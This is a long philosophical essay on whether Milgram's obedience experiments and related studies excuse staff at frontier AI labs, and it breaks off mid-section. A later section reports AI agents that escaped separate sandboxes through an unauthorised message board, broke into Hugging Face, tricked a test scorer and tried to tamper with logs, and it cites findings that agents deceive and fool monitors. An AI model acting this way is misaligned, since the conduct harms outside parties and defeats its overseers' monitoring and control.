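# Obedience Experiments and Salaried Employment: How the Differences Bear on Excuses for AI Lab Staff

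## The obedience experiment and the excuse built on it

Between August 1961 and May 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran a series of experiments at Yale University to test how far ordinary adults would go in hurting a stranger when a scientist told them to. In the version people usually cite, 26 of 40 men kept pressing switches until they had given the stranger what they believed was a 450-volt shock, though the shocks were fake. Milgram introduced his results with a reference to the Nazi death camps, and people have cited them ever since in arguments about those who take part in harmful work. The usual argument is that if two out of three ordinary people would have gone along, nobody has much standing to blame those who did.

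That thought can easily be applied to the staff of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Suppose that some of their work is wrong because it contributes to serious harm or a serious risk of it. The people who do it are mostly decent, and they work under managers in an organisation with a mission. Milgram's result then seems to excuse them. Whether it does depends on how much an hour in his experiment has in common with a career.

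### The hour in the laboratory

For *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) advertised in a newspaper and by post for people to take part in a study of memory and learning. The participants in this version were 40 men aged 20 to 50 from New Haven and the surrounding towns. Postal clerks, engineers and labourers were typical, and the men's education ranged from unfinished elementary school to doctorates. Each man was paid $4.50 and told that the money was his for turning up, whatever happened after that.

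In the laboratory the participant met two men. The experimenter, a biology teacher by profession, wore a gray technician's coat and was impassive and rather stern. The other man, a likable 47-year-old accountant, seemed to be a fellow volunteer but was an accomplice whom Milgram had trained. The experimenter explained that scientists knew almost nothing about how punishment affects learning in people, and that the study needed some people as teachers and others as learners. The participant and the accomplice then drew slips from a hat. Both slips were marked "Teacher", so the participant always taught and the accomplice was always the learner, who took the shocks.

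The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist. When the learner asked about the shocks, the experimenter said they could be extremely painful but caused no permanent tissue damage. The participant received a 45-volt sample shock on his own wrist. He then sat at a panel of 30 switches that went from 15 to 450 volts in 15-volt steps. The labels ran from Slight Shock to Danger: Severe Shock, and the last two switches were marked only XXX. His task was to read out word pairs, test the learner on them, and punish each wrong answer with the next switch up, calling out the voltage first. The learner followed a script with about three wrong answers to every right one.

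For the first 19 switches the participant heard no complaint. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. Participants usually turned to the experimenter, who told them to wait five to ten seconds, count silence as a wrong answer and carry on. The learner pounded again at 315 volts and then fell silent. The psychologist Jerry Burger (2011), in *Alive and well after all these years*, treats a later version as the basic one. In that version the learner protested aloud from 150 volts and demanded his release, and about two in three participants still went to the end.

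When a participant balked, the experimenter used up to four prods in a fixed order. He began with "Please continue", then said that the experiment required it, then that it was absolutely essential, and finally, "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the participant still refused, the session ended. The experimenter also had a stock answer for participants who said that the learner wanted to stop: they must go on until he had learned all the word pairs, whether he liked it or not. *The Perils of Obedience*, Milgram's popular account, shows a milder form of that answer. At 210 volts Gretchen Brandt, a 31-year-old medical technician, said firmly that she did not think they should continue. The experimenter replied with the line about the word pairs, and she objected that the learner had a heart condition.

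In the 1963 baseline condition, each session took under an hour, and nobody stopped before 300 volts. Five men stopped there, four more after 315, and another five between 330 and 375. The remaining 26, or 65%, went to the last switch. When Milgram described the set-up to 14 Yale psychology students, they predicted on average that 1.2% would go that far. The men who obeyed were often distressed. Participants sweated, trembled and dug their fingernails into their flesh, and one observer watched a poised businessman turn within 20 minutes into "a twitching, stuttering wreck" who still obeyed to the end.

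These men faced no penalty for refusing. Milgram points out that the experimenter had no special power to enforce his commands, and the $4.50 was already theirs. He also ran 43 Yale undergraduates without pay and got very similar results, so the money was not what kept participants at the panel. Researchers still dispute how well the findings hold up. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 740 participants from 21 of the conditions. When they announced it in Social Science Space's *Research Ethics* (2014), they mentioned doubts about validity, participants' scepticism and the lack of a standard procedure as problems they had to set aside.

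### Excuses, justifications and threats

To excuse someone is to grant that the act was wrong. The philosophers David Brink and Dana Nelkin build on this point, which they find in both criminal law and everyday morality. In *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility* (2013), they treat wrongdoing and responsibility as separate variables. Blame requires both, so a person can escape it by denying either.

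A *justification* is a reason why an act was not wrong in the circumstances. Someone who smashes a neighbour's window to get a child out of a fire is justified. An *excuse* is a reason why someone who did wrong is not to blame, or is less to blame. A cook who poisons a guest with mushrooms that a reliable grocer mislabelled has done something terrible but has a complete excuse. *Mitigation* is a partial excuse, which lowers blame without removing it. A father who screams at his son after three nights without sleep still owes the boy an apology, but he is less to blame because of the lost sleep. *Duress* is an excuse based on a threat that nobody could fairly expect the person to resist. Brink and Nelkin give the example of a person who drives the getaway car in a robbery because the robbers threaten to hurt someone the driver loves.

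A threat can also justify giving in, if the threatened harm is worse than the wrong demanded. Duress as an excuse covers cases where the threatened harm is smaller than the wrong but still more than a person could or should resist. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, the excuse applies only if "a person of reasonable firmness" could not have withstood the threat, and it is unavailable to anyone who was responsible for ending up under the threat.

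People arguing about AI companies confuse justifications with excuses. An employee who says that less careful people would otherwise do the work is justifying the decision to stay, while one who says that almost anyone in the same position would have stayed is excusing it, and so concedes, at least for the sake of argument, that staying was wrong. Milgram's experiment can support only the excuse, because hardly anyone thinks that the 26 men were right to press the last switch.

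### Fair opportunity

Brink and Nelkin argue that excuses lower blame because blame is fair only where the person had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong, an idea with roots in the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. That opportunity requires both normative competence and situational control. Normative competence consists of two abilities: seeing the moral reasons against an act and acting accordingly. Situational control means being in a setting that gives the person a reasonable chance to use those abilities. Someone with a severe mental illness may lack normative competence, while the getaway driver has it but lacks situational control.

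On this account, a person who was able to see and act on the reasons but failed to has no excuse. Otherwise, weakness of will would excuse everyone who gave in to temptation. Brink and Nelkin reject both simple answers to the harder question of how much ability is enough. Strong responsiveness would require a person to recognise and act on sufficient reason whenever it exists. No wrongdoer meets that standard, so nobody would ever be to blame. Weak responsiveness would require only that the person would do so in at least one situation, which is too little. An agoraphobe who would leave home only under an imminent threat of death meets this standard, yet it would be harsh to blame her for staying indoors. The right standard lies somewhere in between, and responsibility comes in degrees.

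The inner and outer sides may also interact. Adolescents tend to judge less independently than adults and to be less able to resist their peers, so the same group pressure might excuse a teenager but leave an adult fully to blame.

Morse (2023), in *Criminal Responsibility Reconsidered*, doubts that "fair opportunity", the central idea in Brink's theory, adds anything to the specific criteria that fall under it. This hardly matters for comparing the obedience experiment with a job, because the comparison needs only the criteria. Husak (2025), in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, raises a harder problem. He thinks Brink's theory cannot explain why it matters morally that someone did not know they were doing wrong. An employee of a frontier lab may sincerely believe that the work is fine, and if the only test is whether she was able to see otherwise, it is not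 obvious what difference her sincerity makes.

Other philosophers start from attitudes rather than opportunities. Talbert and Wolfendale, in *War Crimes*, argue that soldiers who commit atrocities may be blameworthy if their actions express objectionable attitudes towards the victims, even if they sincerely believe that they are doing right. How a soldier acquired the attitude makes no difference. Ignorance of fact can still excuse, since someone who unknowingly serves a friend poisoned food shows no ill will, but a torturer knows that he is hurting his victim and is ignorant only of its being wrong. Woodside, in a review also titled *War Crimes*, finds some of this circular. When critics say that military culture itself may have produced the soldier's beliefs and values, Talbert and Wolfendale answer that this ignores his agency, but whether he had enough agency to be culpable is the question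 in dispute. On Talbert and Wolfendale's view, Milgram's obedience rates would matter very little. A participant's evident misery might count in his favour, as a sign of concern for the man next door, and an employee's indifference to the people at risk would count against her even if the company had fostered it. The fair opportunity account is more favourable to the Milgram excuse because it treats the setting as relevant in its own right, so the excuse should be judged on that account.

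### The argument in steps

Written out, the step from experiment to employee looks like this:

1. Most ordinary people complied in Milgram's baseline condition.
2. Situational pressure, meaning features of a setting that push most people towards an act whatever their character, lowers the blame of those who give way to it.
3. Frontier lab staff face relevantly similar pressure.
4. So frontier lab staff who do wrong by going along are less to blame for it.

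Philosophers have mostly disputed premise 2. Brink, in *Situationism, Responsibility, and Fair Opportunity*, thinks that Milgram's participants had no excuse that could extend to others. Duress requires a threat that leaves no reasonable alternative, but the participants faced a firm request from a man in a gray coat and were free to leave. If they had an excuse, the setting must have damaged their ability to see or act on moral reasons. The philosopher John Doris has suggested that the wish to comply with authority may have left them unable to act on what they knew. Brink replies that the experiment recorded what people did, not what they were able to do, just as a golfer can miss a putt that he could have made. A good number of participants did stop, and the distress of those who went on suggests that they felt the reasons for stopping. When Milgram let participants choose the level of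 shock, 95% refused to go beyond the point at which the learner protested.

However, an Open University account of research on the tapes of 140 sessions mentions a theory that the experimenter effectively coerced people into giving the shocks because the situation was so traumatic. Brink's point about the putt is correct, but it leaves room for mitigation. He grants that responsibility comes in degrees, and people are less to blame if doing the right thing was harder than usual. A setting in which 65% of people fail is at least some evidence that it was harder there.

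We can grant premise 2 for the sake of argument, since if it is false, the participants were fully to blame and employees cannot use their case as an excuse. That leaves premise 3, whether the pressure on a frontier lab employee is similar in the ways that matter. Brink points to some conditions that may matter when he asks whether the compliant participants would have given serious shocks if they had had more time to consider, if someone had asked them to justify hurting an innocent person, or if they had known the learner. Salaried employees have plenty of time to consider, and demands for justification are fairly common.

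### What held participants at the panel

"Similar pressure" should mean the features that produced the 65%, not just the presence of a boss. Burger lists four of these features and repeats the list in *Situational Features in Milgram's Experiment That Kept His Participants Shocking* (2014), though he presents it as incomplete.

The first factor is that the shocks increased in small steps. Participants began at 15 volts, and each switch made the next one easier. Burger guesses that few if any would have started at 450. He gives two reasons why small steps work. People like to be consistent with what they have just done, and they draw conclusions about themselves from their own behaviour, so a man who has pressed ten switches may come to see himself as the kind of person who presses switches in this setting. The pattern of refusals fits this account. In the version with spoken protests, participants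 were most likely to quit at 150 volts, when the learner first demanded his release and the next switch became a different kind of act. Of those who went past that point, 79% continued to 450 volts. Burger used this figure in his own partial replication, *Replicating Milgram*, which stopped 70 adults at 150 volts for their protection and found obedience only slightly below Milgram's.

Participants could also see someone else as responsible for the harm. The learner protested while the experimenter, backed by a university, encouraged the participant to continue. If the participant asked who was responsible, the experimenter accepted responsibility. Burger and his colleagues later coded transcripts of the replication for remarks in which people spontaneously took responsibility for the learner. Among those who quit early, 66.7% made at least one such remark, compared with 12.2% of those who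 followed the instructions to the end. The gap is large, but it does not establish whether taking responsibility led people to quit, since someone already about to leave has more reason to talk about responsibility than someone who has decided to stay.

The situation was also new to participants. They didn't know what people normally did in it, so they took their cue from the experimenter, the one person who seemed to know, and he behaved as if nothing were wrong. They also had little time to think. They were almost constantly busy finding the word, judging the answer, announcing the voltage and pressing the switch, and the experimenter prodded them whenever they paused. Burger guesses that a few minutes to decide after the first protest would have reduced obedience significantly.

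A career at an AI company seems to have little of the experiment's novelty or hurry, but more of its small steps and divided responsibility. It also seems to share several features that Milgram listed in 1963 but Burger leaves out of his four: a sponsor with an unimpeachable reputation, a purpose that seemed worthy, and the sense of obligation that comes from having volunteered. A person who has joined a respected company because its mission sounded important will recognise all of these.

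### Laboratory and job

Set side by side, the two situations differ on at least seven points.

| | Milgram's laboratory | A job at a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A false cover story, and an assurance that the shocks did no lasting damage | Expert knowledge, and open argument about the risks |
| Time | Seconds between one switch and the next | Months or years to reflect |
| Experience | None with anything similar | Training and practice in the field |
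| Company | The experimenter, and a learner behind a wall | Colleagues, some with doubts of their own |
| Exit | Stand up and go, with the $4.50 | Resign, and lose the salary |
| Harm | One man, next door, now | Possibly very many people, mostly uncertain and in the future |
| Duration | Under an hour | Years |

A disanalogy, a difference between two cases that may block an inference from one to the other, can either weaken or strengthen an excuse. The differences in the right-hand column therefore don't by themselves show that the employee has no excuse.

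A difference between the experiment and employment can weaken the excuse by removing something it depended on. Brink makes this argument about war. Doris and the philosopher Dominic Murphy had claimed that the pressures of war excuse a wide range of crimes, including the abuse of prisoners by American guards at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Brink accepts that a soldier under fire may have a full or partial excuse, because he must decide in an instant, amid noise, exhaustion and grief for dead comrades. Almost none of those pressures were present in the prison, and Brink insists that the excuse must weaken as they do. The employee's years of reflection would weaken the excuse in the same way, provided that hurry was part of what moved Milgram's participants.

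A difference can also strengthen the excuse. Milgram's participants gave up nothing by leaving, but an employee who resigns gives up an income that a family may depend on, perhaps the right to live in the country, and probably some friends. The employee therefore faces a kind of pressure that the participants did not, though it is much milder than the threat the getaway driver faced and may not amount to duress at all.

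The difference can instead replace the old excuse with another. One point in the participant's favor is that the people running the experiment lied to him. An employee who has heard the arguments about AI risk for years cannot say that, but she may say that she weighed them and came to believe her work does more good than harm. This defense does not appeal to pressure. If her belief is true, she has a justification. If it is false but reasonable, she may have an excuse of ignorance, though her ignorance might be culpable because of an earlier failure, such as not reading what she suspected would upset her. She might also be to blame for what she does now because of an earlier choice that led to it, such as taking the job knowing what it might involve. The participant faces neither problem, because he had answered an advertisement for a study of memory.

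Harm is the hardest of the seven to classify. A victim whom nobody can see or name is easier to put out of mind than a man pounding on a wall, which would strengthen the employee's excuse. Because the harm may never happen, it is also unclear whether she has done anything that needs excusing.

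## Visible victims and speculative harm

When a participant in Milgram's laboratory pressed a switch and heard the learner cry out, he thought he knew at once what he had done. An employee of a frontier lab may never find out whether her work hurt anyone. The two cases differ in at least five respects, which don't all bear on blame in the same way. The harm to the learner looked certain and immediate, while harm from AI is uncertain and may be years away. The learner was a particular man whom the participant had just met, but nobody can name the victims of a future disaster. The participant pressed the switch himself, whereas an employee does one of many jobs that contribute to the outcome. And the only expert in the laboratory vouched for the procedure, while experts on AI disagree about whether a disaster will happen at all.

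Milgram's variations test two of these differences fairly directly: how near the victim is and who performs the final act. There is less evidence on certainty and expert disagreement, and only argument on delay.

### The learner comes closer

*The Obedience Experiments*, a chapter on Milgram's research and its critics, compares four versions of the experiment in which he varied how close the learner was to the participant. Each version had 40 participants. In the baseline condition, the learner sat in the next room and only pounded on the wall, and 65% of participants went to the last switch. When participants could also hear him yelp, protest and demand his release, 62.5% did. When he sat in the same room, 40% did. In the closest version, participants had to hold the learner's hand down on a shock plate, and 30% still went to the end.

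The shouting made almost no difference, with 25 obedient participants instead of 26. Obedience fell much more, from 25 to 16, when the learner moved into the room. (The further fall to 12 could easily be chance in groups of this size.) Participants who heard the shouting already knew that the learner was in pain and wanted to stop. Seeing him can't have added much to what they knew, yet far more people refused, so his presence seems to have had an effect that information did not. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes that better information about AI risk would by itself lead employees to refuse.

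Obedience in the series fell as the learner came nearer, so it would probably rise with greater distance, and the victims of an AI disaster are farther away than anyone in Milgram's studies was. But we can't estimate from the series how large the effect would be. All four groups had met the learner, Mr Wallace, and watched the experimenter strap him in, so even the most distant victim was someone the participants had seen and could name. Milgram also changed several things at once when he brought the learner into the room. The participant could now see the pain, the learner could look back at him, and in the closest version the participant had to use force.

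People are less likely to obey when the person giving orders is farther away. When the experimenter left the room and gave his instructions by telephone, only 9 of 40 participants obeyed to the end. In a company, the manager is usually close by and the possible victims are far away, and both conditions favour compliance.

### Someone else presses the switch

In another variation, Milgram gave the participant a supporting task and had an accomplice press the switch. 37 of 40 participants stayed to the end, more than in any other condition. Most lab employees are in a position more like this one than like the baseline condition, where participants pressed the switch themselves and 26 of 40 stayed to the end. An engineer who keeps the computers running during a training run supports the work without performing the act that might cause harm, and so does the recruiter who hired her. Anyone who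 cites Milgram to excuse lab staff should arguably use this variation rather than the baseline.

A compliance rate can rise because the pressure to comply grows or because the reluctance to comply shrinks, so the higher number does not necessarily strengthen the excuse, even though it is hard to blame people for something that nearly everyone does. An accomplice who presses the switch without fuss adds some pressure by setting an example, but he also relieves the participant of the part of the job that people found hardest to bear. To the extent that this relief explains the 37, the participants stayed because staying had become easy, which does not mean that refusing was hard.

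People may also feel less responsible when they leave the last act to someone else. In Burger's replication, participants who continued expressed responsibility for the learner much less often than those who stopped. Burger points out that a participant could blame not only the experimenter but also the scientist who had designed the study or the university that seemed to have approved it. An employee has even more parties to blame, including her manager, the board, the rival company that might otherwise get there first, and the government that allows the work.

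Caspar, Gishoma and Magalhaes de Saldanha da Gama (2022) found a similar link by different means in *On the cognitive mechanisms supporting prosocial disobedience in a post-genocidal context*. They tested 144 people from the first generation born after the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, half of them in Rwanda and half in Belgium. People who felt more responsible when they obeyed, and whose brains responded more strongly to another person's pain, were more likely to resist orders to cause harm. If the response to pain helps people refuse in its own right, they lose that help when the victims of their work are out of sight and perhaps not yet born.

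The answers people give afterwards are less clear. In the four nearness conditions, Milgram asked participants to divide responsibility for the shocks between themselves, the experimenter and the learner. Those who had refused gave themselves the largest share more often than those who had obeyed. But *The Obedience Experiments* recounts that Mantell and Panzarella noticed in 1976 that the obedient participants had assigned themselves almost as much responsibility as they gave the experimenter. In Mantell and Panzarella's own replication, the shares people assigned did not predict who had obeyed. Spontaneous remarks during a session are probably better evidence of what someone felt at the time than a division of blame made afterwards. Even so, Milgram's obedient participants evidently still saw their own part in what happened. A person who still sees that she is responsible does not gain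 an excuse by passing some of the responsibility to others to make the work more comfortable.

### Failing a job applicant

Obedience experiments that use a shock machine have little in common with office work. In the 1980s Wim Meeus and Quinten Raaijmakers, two psychologists at Utrecht, designed one around the kind of harm that people can do in an office. In *Administrative Obedience* (1986), they called this harm psychological-administrative violence and considered it typical of the time.

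The participants met someone they took for a job applicant, who had come to the laboratory for a test that would decide whether he got the job. The experimenter ordered them, as part of a research project, to make the applicant nervous and disturb him while he worked, which they did by reading out negative remarks about his performance. He became more and more agitated, and if the participant made all the remarks, the applicant failed the test and remained unemployed. Whenever a participant hesitated, the experimenter used prods much like Milgram's.

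More than 90% of participants in Meeus and Raaijmakers's experiment carried out the orders, although they thought them unfair and did not enjoy the task. *The Obedience Experiments* gives rates of 83% and 91% for two baseline groups, both well above Milgram's 65%. Meeus and Raaijmakers had predicted higher obedience because their procedure involved no physical violence.

They then varied the procedure, as Milgram had. When the experimenter left the room, obedience fell by about as much as it had for Milgram. When two other supposed participants rebelled, only 16% obeyed. Two other variations had no counterpart in Milgram's work and come closer to an employee's situation. Warning participants in advance what the experiment would involve did not reduce obedience, but telling them they were legally responsible for what they did reduced it.

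The warning counts against a natural explanation of Milgram's results, that people obeyed because he took them by surprise. The Utrecht participants who had notice could have stayed at home or arrived ready to refuse, but they complied at much the same rate as the rest. Advance notice of an afternoon's task is very different from years in a profession, but the result suggests that knowing what is coming is not enough to make people refuse. It also shows why people who comply equally can deserve different amounts of blame. A participant who had notice behaved no worse than one who had none, but he had a weaker excuse because he couldn't claim that the orders surprised him. So even if lab employees go along with harmful work as readily as Milgram's participants did, they may not be equally excused.

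The effect of legal responsibility is even harder to reconcile with an excuse. Participants who would have obeyed stopped when they saw a risk to themselves, so they were able to stop. They lacked sufficient concern for the applicant. The pressure on them can't have been very great if something as ordinary as a statement about legal responsibility was enough to stop them. A defender of the excuse could reply that almost anyone can resist with a strong enough incentive, and that Brink and Nelkin would not blame their agoraphobe merely because she would leave the house to save her life. But a statement about legal responsibility is a far weaker incentive than a threat of death.

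The Utrecht studies are still a poor match for frontier AI in one respect. Meeus and Raaijmakers described the harm as definite, and it fell on a single person whose distress the participants witnessed. Their experiment shows that people comply more readily when nobody gets physically hurt, but it didn't test how people behave when the harm is only a possibility.

### Uncertain harm and divided experts

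The best evidence on uncertainty comes from an old dispute about whether Milgram's participants believed the shocks were real. Martin Orne and Charles Holland argued in 1968 that participants must have inferred from the experimenter's calm while the learner screamed that nothing terrible was happening. In the 1970s Don Mixon tested a related idea by asking people to act the part of the participant. Obedience fell substantially when his framing removed the suggestion that the learner was safe, and rose when it gave people reason to think the learner would come to no harm.

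Milgram also had data suggesting that participants believed the shocks were real. They said after the session that they had caused extreme pain, and only a minority reported serious doubts about the shocks in follow-up questionnaires. He added that some may have reported doubts because it was easier to think they had suspected a sham than to accept that they had hurt a man. Mixon's role-players knew they were acting, and how people behave in a pretence is weak evidence of how they would behave in a real situation. Still, it would be surprising if doubt about the harm had no effect, and an employee has far more room for doubt than Milgram's participants did.

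This kind of doubt differs from ignorance, though the two are easily confused. Someone who drives home drunk will probably arrive without hurting anybody, and may know quite precisely how likely that is. She is uncertain whether she will cause harm, but she knows the risk and is to blame for taking it. The same goes for an employee who thinks there is a 2% chance that her company's models will contribute to a catastrophe. She can plead ignorance only if she did not know of the risk or badly underestimated it, and even then she may be to blame for her ignorance.

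An underestimate of harm is easier to defend when experts disagree. In *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years*, Blass (1999) showed students about 12 minutes of Milgram's film, ending just after a participant had given the 180-volt shock, and asked them to rank six explanations of why the man kept going. Trust in the experimenter as a scientific expert, who had said that the shocks were not dangerous, came first with an average rank of 2.31. The experimenter's perceived right to give instructions followed at 2.40 and fear of some penalty at 2.71, with no significant difference between them. These rankings are onlookers' guesses made some 30 years after the event, but they fit a variation of Milgram's experiment in which two experimenters gave contradictory instructions and none of the 20 participants gave the maximum shock.

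A lab employee constantly hears experts contradict each other. If this affected her as it did Milgram's subjects, we might expect her to stop, or at least to find stopping much easier. I think the pattern carries over badly, for two reasons.

The two experimenters stood in the same room and disagreed about what the participant should do next, so whoever stopped was still obeying one of them. A lab employee's managers may all be telling her to carry on, while most of the experts who think AI development is too dangerous work elsewhere. The disagreement among experts also lets her choose from respectable authorities who say the harm won't come, which no participant could do. If she has weighed both sides and sincerely finds the optimists more convincing, her belief may be reasonable even if it is false. But the disagreement excuses her much less if she sided with the optimists because their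 view let her keep her job.

Delay affects blame less than it seems to. A man who hides a bomb with a ten-year timer is no less to blame than one who throws a grenade. But delay usually also lowers the probability of harm, because other people may find a way to prevent it in the meantime. The person who contributed to the harm also does not hear a victim cry out from the next room, as many participants in the obedience experiments did, so she lacks that warning that something is wrong.

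### Ignorance and anguish

Remote harm therefore makes the employee's ignorance more plausible, because she can fail to notice a risk that has no visible victim and may never materialise. But it also weakens the excuse that she was under overwhelming pressure, because it removes most of the evidence that made Milgram's participants seem to be under such pressure.

That evidence was the participants' struggle. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, a teaching text on the classic studies, describes many who sweated, trembled and tried to help the learner by stressing the correct answer or reading it more loudly. Blass quotes Milgram on people who felt that they ought to stop but "were unable to translate this conviction into action". If that description is accurate, they could see the moral reasons but found it very hard to act on them, which is what the fair opportunity account requires for mitigation.

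Milgram thought that people obeyed when binding factors, such as the gradual increase in shocks and their sense of obligation to the experimenter, outweighed sources of strain, such as the learner's cries. Anguished obedience is therefore a sign of strong pressure, because only strong binding factors could keep someone in place under heavy strain. A remote victim causes little strain, so weak binding factors are enough. An employee who works contentedly on a dangerous project may be under no more pressure than someone who stays in any other job because it is comfortable.

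Some employees are deeply distressed by their work, and for them the comparison with Milgram's participants is closer. But someone who is tormented by a risk can hardly say that she was unaware of it, so nobody can rely fully on both that comparison and a plea of ignorance.

One could argue that the invisibility of the victims is itself a kind of pressure. People generally care more about one person in front of them than about a large number of people in a table, and employees did not choose this tendency. It deserves some weight as mitigation, but less in a profession whose members reason about probabilities all day and would not accept "I couldn't picture it" as an explanation for a failure in their own systems.

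### An illustrative sum

A crude calculation shows how large a remote and uncertain harm can be. Suppose that 1,000 people contribute equally to a project that raises the chance of a disaster by one percentage point, and that the disaster would kill a million people. The project then causes 10,000 expected deaths, or ten per contributor. If a contributor who left would be replaced by someone who did 90% of the same harm, her decision to stay causes one expected death.

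The same figures can be described in a way that is much more comfortable for the contributor. Her share of the added risk is one in 100,000, or one in a million after accounting for the person who would replace her. She can truthfully say that her work will almost certainly not affect whether anyone dies. A shaking participant who thought there was a one in ten chance that he was killing the learner would have been responsible for a tenth of an expected death.

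The result depends heavily on the first assumption, which is the one that experts dispute:

| Rise in the chance of disaster | Expected deaths | Per contributor | Per contributor if 90% replaceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 10,000 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 percentage points | 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The calculation leaves out the project's benefits. If the project also led to medical advances that saved 20,000 lives in expectation, it would save more people than it killed, and the employee might have a justification and need no excuse. Replaceability doesn't help her justify the work, though. If a successor would do nine-tenths of the harm and nine-tenths of the good, she adds only the remaining tenth of each, so a job that does more harm than good is still harmful on balance.

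The calculation also treats all contributors alike, even though a safety researcher may lower the risk and a few senior engineers may account for much of the increase. Dividing the total by 1,000 assumes that contributions add up, but one departure might change nothing while 200 might stop the work. It also omits what the employee does after leaving, which could be useless or matter more than the job.

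One of Milgram's variations includes a replaceable participant. After the experimenter left the room, an accomplice posing as an ordinary volunteer began giving orders on his own initiative. When participants refused, as most did, the accomplice started to give the shocks himself. He reached 450 volts in 11 of 16 sessions, even though most of the participants who failed to stop him resisted a good deal. Those who did stop him seem to have intervened physically, by unplugging the generator or restraining him. Participants who refused avoided giving the shocks themselves, but protecting the learner required more than refusal. An employee who says that her resignation would change nothing may be right, but she would then have to explain why she considered no other alternative.

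### Harm on the record by late 2026

How far an employee can call the harm speculative depends on the date. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to establish what had happened, and described their investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

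The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, each in a separate sandbox meant to isolate it. From 7 to 13 July, about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents coordinated the break-in there over several days. In a summary for Redwood under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents found a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then worked together for days to trick the scorer into accepting the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

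This intrusion hit a real company, so the victim was identifiable, and the harm came within days. But the harm was far smaller than a disaster that kills a million people. The agents appear to have been pursuing a better score, which fits what METR had found shortly before. In its progress report for June, METR (2026) concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions, some of them egregious, to finish the task or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. It also found that monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that the systems varied in quality and agents could disable or fool them.

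Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely can point out that agents in separate sandboxes found a way to coordinate against an outside target, apparently for a test score. A sceptic can answer that they did it only for a test score, and that investigators reconstructed much of what they did. We can't tell from the incident whether the project in the calculation above adds one percentage point to the risk or a hundredth of a point.

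Before the summer of 2026, an employee might have regarded a coordinated attack by her company's own agents as a thought experiment. By September, anyone at a frontier lab who followed the news knew that it had happened, which narrows what she can say she did not know. Because the agents performed the final act, the staff who built and tested them were one step further from the harm than the 37 participants who sat by while another man pressed the switch. That extra step may make the work feel more innocent, but after July an employee could no longer treat what the agents might do as pure speculation.

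## Being rushed and having time to think

Knowing about a risk does little good without time to think about it, and Milgram's participants had hardly any. Burger realised how demanding their task was only when he began practising it for his replication. For each item, the participant had to find the right question, read it out, note the learner's answer, judge it and tell him whether it was correct. If it was wrong, the participant gave the right answer, found the next switch, announced the voltage and pressed the switch before moving on to the next item. The experimenter had told the participant to keep things moving "at a brisk pace", and answered any pause with a prod or the next instruction.

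The learner gave three wrong answers for every right one, so a participant who reached the thirtieth switch had worked through about 40 items in less than an hour. That allowed at most a minute and a half per item, which is not a frantic pace, but the task took up nearly all of that time. Pausing to think, even for a moment, was a small act of defiance, because the participant had to stop working and the experimenter spoke as soon as he did.

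Burger cites research in which distracting tasks made people worse at judging the quality of an argument and at working out why others behave as they do. Busy people attend to whatever is most obvious, which in the obedience experiments was an expert telling them to carry on. He guesses from this that a few minutes' pause after the first protests would have reduced obedience, but he cites no experiment that tested the idea.

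There is some reason to doubt the guess. In the version with spoken protests, the learner first demanded his release at the tenth switch, at 150 volts. A participant who obeyed to the end pressed 20 more switches after that, so he had many chances to take in anything he had missed. A pause would also change more than the time available, especially if the experimenter left the room, since his absence alone sharply reduced obedience. A clean test would have the experimenter stay and sit in silence for five minutes. Without one, we have to rely on experiments that varied hurry or mental load in other settings.

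### Hurry in an alley

The best-known experiment on hurry is Darley and Batson's *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973). They recruited students at Princeton Theological Seminary for what they described as a study of religious education and vocations. Each student read a short passage, then walked to the next building to record a talk about it. Before they left, an assistant told some students that they were already late, others to go straight over, and the rest that they would probably have to wait a few minutes when they got there. In an alley on the way, a man sat slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed, and he coughed twice and groaned as the student went by.

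Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered some kind of help, which included just telling someone else about the man. The figure was 45% for those who had to go straight over and 10% for those who were late. About half of the students were on their way to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, and several of them stepped over the man. The topic of the talk made no significant difference to whether students helped.

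Sixteen of the 40 students helped. The percentages represent 5 of 8, 10 of 22 and 1 of 10 students, so the well-known 10% is a single student. The effect of hurry was statistically significant, but the sample was too small to estimate its size precisely.

The students' later accounts are more useful for judging an excuse. When interviewed afterwards, almost all of those in a hurry mentioned the man as someone who, on reflection, might have needed help, but many had not realized this while they were near him. Darley and Batson conclude that, under time pressure, these students did not see the scene as calling for an ethical decision. Others arrived anxious and upset, and seem to have decided not to stop because the experimenter was depending on them to be somewhere. Darley and Batson attribute this to conflict rather than callousness.

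On the fair opportunity account, hurry kept some students from seeing a reason to stop, while others saw the reason but felt obliged to be on time. Milgram's participants can hardly have resembled the first group, because a man shouting to be let out is difficult to overlook. They were more like the second group, and it isn't clear that more time would have helped those students much, except by removing the obligation to be punctual. The alley experiment therefore supports Burger's guess less than it first seems to. It also tested whether people would stop to help, and walking past a stranger is easier than giving him a shock.

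### A doctor who would not stop

*A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* (Violato, Witschen and colleagues, 2021) came closer to Milgram's situation. The researchers asked 59 Canadian students, 40 in respiratory therapy and 19 training as advanced paramedics, to assist a senior doctor in a simulated emergency. The patient was a mannequin and the doctor was an actor. The doctor kept trying to insert a breathing tube while the patient's oxygen level fell, and brushed off questions and offers of help. At some point he usually said that he was ultimately responsible for what happened.

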